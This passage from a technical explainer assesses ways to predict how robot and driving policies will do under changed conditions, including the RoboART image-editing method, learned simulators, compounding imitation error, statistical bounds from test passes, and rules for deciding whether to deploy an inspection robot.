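| Hybrid | 100 edited | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Diffusion | 100 edited | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Hybrid | About 20 real | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Diffusion | About 20 real | 0.8 | 0.21 |

The rank correlation would be 1 if RoboART had ranked the factors from most to least harmful in exactly the right order. A mean error of 0.10 means the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average.

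Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person nearby made hardly any difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table would matter far more, and that blue light would harm the diffusion policy more than the hybrid one.

The low prediction for table height may be partly due to colour, because the edit recoloured the mat before zooming in to make the table seem closer. Colour alone can affect the score, and a blue mat was among the three conditions with the lowest predictions for the hybrid policy.

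It is also hard to say how much RoboART improves on an informed guess. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, note that earlier benchmarks usually found robot policies more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background. A tester who knew only this could have guessed that table height would be a problem, but not that the two policies would differ under blue light. Majumdar and colleagues argue that such effects are hard to predict by intuition, but they didn't test how well people can predict them.

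The retraining experiment used the three conditions in which the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height. The team collected about 100 demonstrations in each condition, roughly an hour's worth, and trained on 20% new data and 80% old. The largest gain was sevenfold, which is possible only from a starting rate of about 14% or less, so the policy had rarely succeeded in at least one of these conditions, as predicted.

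Success also rose two- to fivefold under the other colours of light and mat, for which the team had collected no new demonstrations. This weakens the experiment as evidence for the predictions, because it suggests that almost any varied demonstrations might have helped. A policy retrained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions would have shown whether that was true, but the team compared the new policy only with the old one.

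### How much of the error is noise

The real success rates are also estimates. With 20 trials and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11, so the measured rate will often be 10 points off. The predictions also vary because they come from a sample of 100 images. Together, these two sources of error would give even a perfect method a mean error of up to about 0.10.

The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could measure. Majumdar and colleagues describe 0.19 as roughly within the noise too. That description is fair for a single factor, but an average over twelve factors should be much closer to 0.10 if noise is the only cause.

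An error in the success rate measured in ordinary conditions could explain part of the gap, since it would push all twelve predictions in the same direction. That rate came from 30 trials, so its standard error is about 0.09. If the diffusion policy's true rate was 75%, the threshold was too low and RoboART flagged too many images under every factor.

The rank correlations are also uncertain. With only twelve factors, a measured value of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Several factors are variations on one another, such as the three colours of light, so the experiment covers fewer than twelve distinct kinds of change.

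The results also depend on the detector's settings. Majumdar and colleagues varied k and the number of training images used for comparison. For the hybrid policy, the mean error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. For the diffusion policy, it stayed between 0.19 and 0.25, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. The main results use settings at or near the best of those tried. A tester can't tell which settings are best without running trials in the new conditions.

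The hybrid policy's prediction error doubled with real images, which is puzzling because real images should have improved the predictions if flaws in the edits caused most of the error. The team points out that it had five times fewer real images than edited ones. With about 20 images and 20 trials per factor, noise could produce a mean error of about 0.13 at most, so the small sample explains only part of the 0.20 error.

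Two errors may have partly cancelled when the detector used edited images. The lighting edits, for example, did not change the objects' shadows, so they may have been milder than the real change in lighting. If the detector also tends to overestimate how much unfamiliar conditions hurt performance, a milder edit would make its prediction more accurate.

The diffusion policy's results on real images fit this explanation. The detector flagged most of the images, and the team considered the threshold too strict. They recalculated it as though the policy's ordinary success rate were 0.80 instead of 0.65. Because they had only 70 ordinary images for setting the threshold, this moved it from the 47th smallest score to the 57th. The error of 0.21 was calculated with the new threshold, and a tester without real trials would have had little reason to make this correction.

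### Unfamiliar images and wrong actions

RoboART does not use the action the policy chooses. If a green mat produces an unusual embedding but the policy still grasps objects well on it, RoboART will predict failures that don't happen. These false predictions waste some effort but are otherwise harmless.

The opposite error, predicting too high a success rate, is dangerous. Suppose the inspection robot's network has learned to turn at the yellow floor marking and ignores barriers. If the tester adds a barrier to an image of an open passage with bare floor, the embedding will hardly change. The detector will classify the image as familiar, so the predicted success rate will stay high, and the real robot will drive into the barrier. An ordinary edited-input check would expose the fault.

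This problem was unlikely to appear in the robot-arm experiment. A good policy should ignore most of the twelve factors, so any large change in the embedding was a bad sign. The main exception was the table's height, since the arm had to reach to a different level. A method like RoboART is therefore better suited to edits that should leave the robot's actions unchanged than to edits that should change them.

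The detector also uses only images from the first moment of each episode. This may be enough for a grasping task, because the first overhead image shows the whole table, but an inspection robot's first image won't show a barrier two corners away. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates a VLA model's chance of success from its internal representations, both before the robot moves and during the run, because developing failures are often visible only after the robot has started. Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending RoboART in a similar way, by scoring edited images from several moments in each episode.

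They also point out that RoboART can't detect a change that no camera shows. If someone replaces a can with a heavier one that looks identical, the images will be the same as before and so will the prediction. A deck on the rig that looks dry but is slippery would be another example. They suggest using a simulator for such changes, although a simulator differs from the real world in its own ways.

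They also acknowledge that RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object may have a different shape in each view. Artefacts like this can make an image unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the factor being tested. Null edits would measure this effect. In the worked example, about 35% of untouched images exceed the threshold, so about 35% of null edits should too. If 45% do, the editing tool accounts for ten percentage points of any predicted fall in success.

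### Later methods and their errors

No one seems to have independently repeated the twelve-factor experiment. The closest follow-up is *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), by a Princeton group that includes Majumdar. The group used embedding similarity to decide which conditions needed more demonstrations. They compared training images with unedited first images from the new conditions, so their results test the detector without the image editor.

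On three simulated tasks, policies trained with 20 added demonstrations chosen with the help of this score succeeded in an average of 63.2% of trials. Spreading the 20 demonstrations evenly over all the conditions gave 52.5%. With 100 added demonstrations the gap was smaller, at 66.9% against 64.1%, and the even spread did better on one of the three tasks. Using measured success rates instead of embeddings gave 61.3% with 20 demonstrations and 68.6% with 100. The embeddings were nearly as useful as test runs for choosing data, at least in these tasks.

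Zha and colleagues also tried the method on π0 with a real arm. The score identified the most valuable pair of conditions in two of three tasks, but it didn't always put the rest in the right order. This is weak evidence because there were so few pairs to choose from. The result also depended on which part of the network supplied the embedding, and embeddings from a different part were useful mainly for identifying the least valuable pair.

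A rival approach, *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), does examine the policy's actions, comparing those it predicts with an expert's in held-out demonstrations. The usual average error is a poor guide to success because an arm can carry a bottle across the table in many acceptable ways, and these harmless differences outweigh the error in the brief moment of grasping. The method therefore uses an AI model to find the short intervals where precision matters and counts only the errors there. Over 27 simulated policies, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect.

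This method can catch a policy that confidently does the wrong thing in a familiar-looking scene. But it needs expert demonstrations in every condition of interest, a requirement RoboART avoids by editing images. The method also ranks policies without predicting how often any of them will succeed. When Huang and colleagues changed the background and table texture, the correlation was weaker, partly because many of the policies almost never succeeded and were hard to tell apart.

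Other recent systems generate videos of what would happen as the policy acts, and count the successes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which Majumdar co-wrote, starts these videos from edited images and describes RoboART's method as a heuristic because that method uses only the first frames. For one policy under four kinds of change, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but the predictions were too low. *DreamTrue* (2026) and *ViTacWorld* (2026) report errors that can be compared with RoboART's.

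| Method | Success rates compared | Checked against | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART, hybrid policy | 12 factors | Real trials | 10 | 0.8 |
| RoboART, diffusion policy | 12 factors | Real trials | 19 | 0.7 |
| *ViTacWorld* | 3 versions of a policy on 4 tasks | Real trials | 12.33 | 0.790 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies on 3 tasks, each in 2 settings | Simulation | 7.08 | 0.937 |

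The video methods are not clearly more accurate on this evidence. *DreamTrue* has the smallest error, but it was tested against a simulator and was given the policies' recorded actions, so it only had to predict their outcome. *ViTacWorld* used 50 real trials for each success rate, so noise explains less of its error than of RoboART's. It underestimated success by 9 points on average and was wrong by 26 points in one case. It also compared versions of a policy on fixed tasks, a different problem from predicting the effect of new lighting. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates, but this is across six policies, each averaged over 90 sessions, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts the effect of a particular change either.

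Liao and colleagues still run real trials but try to reduce the number needed. They vary the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. After each trial, a statistical model estimates the policy's score for every untried combination and how uncertain each estimate is. It then selects the next trial to reduce that uncertainty. They ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks to check the method. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing combinations at random.

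Their method begins with a few randomly chosen trials because the model initially has no information about the policy. RoboART's predictions could supply a better starting point, and early trials would show whether those predictions were wrong.

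## From edited inputs to a decision to deploy

RoboART scores only the first image of each run, and most edited-input checks cover a single prediction. A deployed robot makes thousands of predictions in a row, and each action changes the next image.

Suppose the inspection robot comes to a barrier and its network predicts a U-turn that is slightly too wide. After one step, the robot is a few centimetres nearer the wall than the demonstrator ever drove. The next image differs a little from the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be slightly worse, and the robot may drift until it scrapes the wall. The policy would have passed a check on the first image, because a U-turn was the right response. A bad first action can also lead to a good run, as with the TurtleBot3 that first drove forward and then avoided the boxes.

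### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a wrong action in the scenes the demonstrator encountered. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's, then

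J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the run's length. The table applies this to a policy that is wrong once in 1,000 actions (ε = 0.001), assuming the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

| Steps in the run | Expected wrong actions if the robot recovers at once | If it never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
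| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a robot never recovers from a wrong action, every later action is wrong too, and doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong actions. At 1,000 steps, the limit allows every action to be wrong, so it gives no reassurance. A robot that makes ten predictions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

The limit describes the worst case. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems, but they also give a condition for slower growth. If each mistake adds at most u to the cost of the run, the limit becomes uTε, which is 5 for the 1,000-step run when u = 5. A robot in a wide passage might meet this condition because it has room to correct itself.

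The slower limit, however, uses a different ε, which is the policy's error rate in the scenes that the policy itself reaches. Recordings of the demonstrator's driving don't contain those scenes, so Ross and colleagues let the policy drive, ask the demonstrator for the right action in each scene, and add the answers to the training data. A tester can likewise save images from the robot's practice runs, including moments when it had drifted, and edit those as well.

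### How well offline scores have predicted driving

An early study found that the choice of recordings affects how well a network's error on them predicts its driving. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator. They compared each network's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. With recordings of normal driving from one forward camera, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 with three cameras, two of them facing 30 degrees to the side. A sideways view resembles what a car sees after it has turned off course.

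All three figures come from the half of the networks with the lowest offline error. Leaving out the worst networks narrowed the range of errors, which probably weakened the correlations.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed every time, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief, large error hardly changes an average. A tester who looks only at average displacement in an edited-input check can miss the same kind of fault, so the results should also include the largest error at any step.

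Newer driving models show a similar pattern. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models scored both on recordings and in CARLA. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement from the human driver's path and the closed-loop driving score, but the values in their table give about −0.14. With seven models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

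A different open-loop score matched the driving score much more closely. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, scores a single four-second path on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Across eight models, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone but only 0.45 for the collision measure, partly because all the models scored close to the maximum on it. SafeDrive, a cautious model, ranked third on recordings but fifth in CARLA, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that being slightly slow for four seconds barely lowers the score, but over a whole route the car misses a green light, waits, and eventually runs out of time. Eight models are too few to be conclusive, but the results support measuring clearance and progress rather than displacement alone.

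Some failures on real robots never appear in recordings. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. He compared their errors on 25 demonstrations not used in training with the results of 930 real runs. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position. The error on recordings could not reveal this failure because the demonstrator moved the arm in every one. Cutting the idle moments from the start of the training demonstrations raised success from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, a gain that the error on recordings did not predict.

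The comparison between kinds of policy is not quite fair, because Cowling measured the error over 24 steps for the worst performer and over 50 or 100 for the others. For SmolVLA, one of the other policies, error predicted success well in the runs where the arm moved, with a rank correlation of −0.81. But error also fell almost exactly in step with the number of training demonstrations, so it may have predicted success little better than that number alone.

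None of these studies edited the inputs, so they don't measure how well passing a test on edited inputs predicts a successful run. They do suggest additions to the test sheet, such as images of the robot standing still at the start of a drive. If every recorded image comes from the middle of a drive, the test won't show whether the robot starts moving.

### Running the policy from the edited scene

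The next level of testing uses a learned simulator to let the policy act in the edited scene without anyone physically building it. A learned simulator is a model trained on recordings to generate the camera images that would follow from a robot's movements. The policy receives the edited image and chooses an action, the simulator generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. This makes the test closed-loop, so it can reveal compounding errors.

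*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes such a system for a two-armed robot at a table. The team trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, further on robot recordings. An image editor changes the overhead camera's picture, for example by adding a pink brush. A second version of Veo then generates matching views for the side camera and the two wrist cameras, and the policy runs for eight seconds. People watch the resulting video and mark it as a success or a failure.

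The team first tested eight versions of a policy on 80 ordinary combinations of scene and instruction, and the simulator ranked the versions accurately. They then tested five versions under four kinds of edit: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. To check the predictions, they rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

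For the best policy, the simulator predicted that an unfamiliar object would do the most harm, the background less, and the toys least. The real trials gave much the same order. To measure ranking errors, the team compared each kind of edit with those the simulator had placed on the wrong side of it, and recorded the largest real difference in success rate. These differences averaged 0.06, so the ranking mistakes involved conditions with similar success rates. The earlier correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach it about 7% of the time.

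The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot moved its arm towards a familiar banana instead. In another edited scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In a third, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team reproduced these dangerous scenes with props, and the real robot behaved as predicted. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a predicted danger turns out to be real.

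The simulator sometimes produces physically impossible events. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The simulator also models contact with small objects unreliably. A tester can't treat its low predicted success rates as a safety margin, because the same weakness could make a slipping grasp look secure. The eight-second limit is also a problem, since an inspection round lasts minutes.

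A driving simulator can start from a recorded drive. Zhao and colleagues used one such system, RECAST (2026), to compare damaged and complete vehicles. It renders a view of the edited street, lets the planner choose a path, moves the car and renders the next view. The collision results depended heavily on how the added vehicle looked, and Zhao and colleagues did not check them against real drives.

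*Point as Skeleton* (2026) points out that reconstructed streets are most reliable near the path the car originally drove. This is awkward for must-change edits because, if an added obstacle makes the car swerve widely, the simulator has to render places the cameras barely saw just when the result matters most.

A sensible control is to simulate the unedited drive first. *Cam2Sim* (2026) supports this by replaying a recorded drive from the original viewpoints, then letting a steering network drive through the same reconstructed scene and logging its commands. If a policy completed a drive in reality but crashes in the simulated copy, the tester shouldn't trust a crash after an edit. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) swaps one image simulator for another while keeping the traffic, the physics and the starting state the same. If the policy then behaves differently, its behaviour depends on how the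 images were made, but if it behaves the same, both simulators could still be wrong in the same way.

### What a count of passes supports

Suppose a policy passes all 30 edits on a sheet. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 30 passes is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

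A policy that fails 9.5% of the time would still pass all 30 tests one time in twenty, so 30 passes without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 passes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. With one failure in 30 tests, the bound is 14.9%.

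A failure rate of 9.5% is high for a robot that works all day. If the robot meets five barriers on each round and the failures are independent, about 39% of its rounds will include at least one failure.

Even this bound holds only if the tester drew the edits at random from the conditions of deployment. An operator's choices are not a random sample, so the failure rate they produce is not an estimate of the failure rate on the rig. It will be too low if the operator picks the obstacles from the demonstrations, and too high if the operator looks for weaknesses.

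Thirty edits may also amount to far fewer than 30 tests. If they all come from three recordings, and the policy tends to pass or fail all the edits of a recording together, the tester effectively has three results. Zero failures in three gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. Pooling different kinds of edit causes a similar problem. If 20 of the 30 are must-not-change edits, only 10 test whether the policy responds to obstacles, and zero failures in 10 gives an upper bound of 26%.

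A third way to invalidate the count is to retrain the policy until it passes and then report the 30 passes. The formula no longer applies because the tester has selected the policy for passing those edits.

Hand-picked edits are still worth running, because one confirmed failure proves that a fault exists, however the tester found the edit. To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs a second set of edited images. One way to build it is to draw images at random from ordinary shifts, then draw the obstacle and its position at random from the site's records of what has blocked its passages. This gives a defensible bound on the failure rate for the kinds of obstacle in the records, but only for single predictions, not whole runs.

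### Faults that no edit can show

Some dangers lie outside the input altogether, so no number of edits will reveal them.

Friction affects how far a robot travels while braking, but may not change how the deck looks. A robot braking from speed v stops after about v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, it stops in 0.19 metres on a dry deck with μ = 0.6, but needs 1.15 metres on an oily one with μ = 0.1. If the two decks look alike, the model predicts the same path on both. If the model takes the robot's speed as an input, the tester can edit that reading to imitate a slipping wheel. This edit shows how the model reacts to slipping, but not when the wheels will slip.

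A change in mass is just as hard to see. A robot carrying a full equipment box may brake later or tip on a turn it managed easily when empty. Delay is also hard to see in a test on stored images, because a real robot keeps moving while it processes each image. If 0.3 seconds pass between taking the picture and turning the wheels, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.45 metres, more than the 0.3-metre clearance on the example test sheet.

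With an actuator fault, the policy's prediction is right, but the robot doesn't carry it out accurately. A worn motor might turn the robot 80 degrees when the controller commands 90. The camera will show the error, and the policy may correct it, but the tester has to run the robot to find out whether it does.

People who react to the robot are the hardest case, because a worker pasted into an image never steps aside or moves to the same side as the robot. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in NAVSIM, where other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. A car that cuts in sharply can look safe because the driver behind never has to brake. A very cautious car can also score well, although in real traffic it might never find a gap to enter.

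These faults need other tests, such as braking trials on a wet deck with and without a load, timing measurements, runs with one motor weakened, and supervised trials with people who know where the stop button is.

### Making the decision

The operator should write down the decision rules before seeing any results, for the same reason that the tester writes down the expected responses. A failure counts only if it remains after the controls for faulty edits and random variation.

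| Confirmed result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The path hits an obstacle or person that could appear anywhere on the route, such as a fallen pipe | Do not deploy |
| The policy turns for the floor marking and ignores the barrier | Do not deploy, even if every barrier on the site now has a marking |
| The policy fails only in a condition the site can exclude, such as one dark passage | Deploy elsewhere, with a physical or software barrier at the passage |
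| The path turns too late for the robot's stopping distance at full speed | Set a lower speed limit, then repeat the edits and braking tests at that speed |
| The path moves for no reason but keeps the required clearance | Deploy if everything else passes, and record the fault for the next retraining |
| The policy passes with little clearance to spare | Re-stage the scene before deciding |

Passes in other rows don't offset a failure in the first two. A policy that drives through a fallen pipe is unsafe even if it responds correctly to cones 29 times. Reliance on the marking blocks deployment because paint wears off and crews put barriers in new places, so the site can't guarantee that the marking will be there.

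Restricting where the robot operates is a common-sense response to a limited fault, and Majumdar and colleagues list choosing where to deploy as one use of RoboART's predictions. Stating the restriction in the manual is not enough, because that won't stop the robot from entering a dark passage when a lamp fails.

Next, the tester re-stages some edits on the real robot, using soft obstacles, a low speed and a person at the stop button. The tester starts with the scenes with the least clearance and any surprising results from a search. The tester should also re-stage a few ordinary passes chosen at random, because re-staging only the failures can expose false alarms but not faults that the edits missed. The robot should start several metres back and slightly off its usual line, so that its own errors accumulate before it reaches the obstacle. If it hits an obstacle that it avoided in the edited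 image, the tester should stop relying on edits of that kind until someone finds the cause.

Testing with stationary obstacles is not enough if people or vehicles move through the area where the robot will operate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises backing any strong claim about a driving model with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

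The test record should let someone else repeat the decision. It should include the original and edited inputs, the editing tool and its version, the seeds, the dated expectations, the null edits, every output, and the discarded edits with the reason for each. It should also identify the exact policy version, the camera positions and the controller settings, because a pass applies only to that combination. If a technician remounts a camera, the tester has to repeat the image checks. If an engineer changes only the controller, the predictions on stored images stay valid, but the results of the real runs don't.

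Earlier passes no longer count once a policy is retrained, even on the same data. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The models' errors on recordings not used in training differed by about 1%, but in ten real runs of each model, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. An operator who approved the fourth model and then installed the first would have had a robot that usually didn't move. The old edits are still useful, alongside new ones, for checking whether a known fault has returned.

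The inspection robot uses a separate network for each of the eight segments of its route, so after one network is retrained, the other seven don't need to be retested on stored images. The tester still has to repeat the real runs through the next segment, because the robot may now enter it at a different position or angle.
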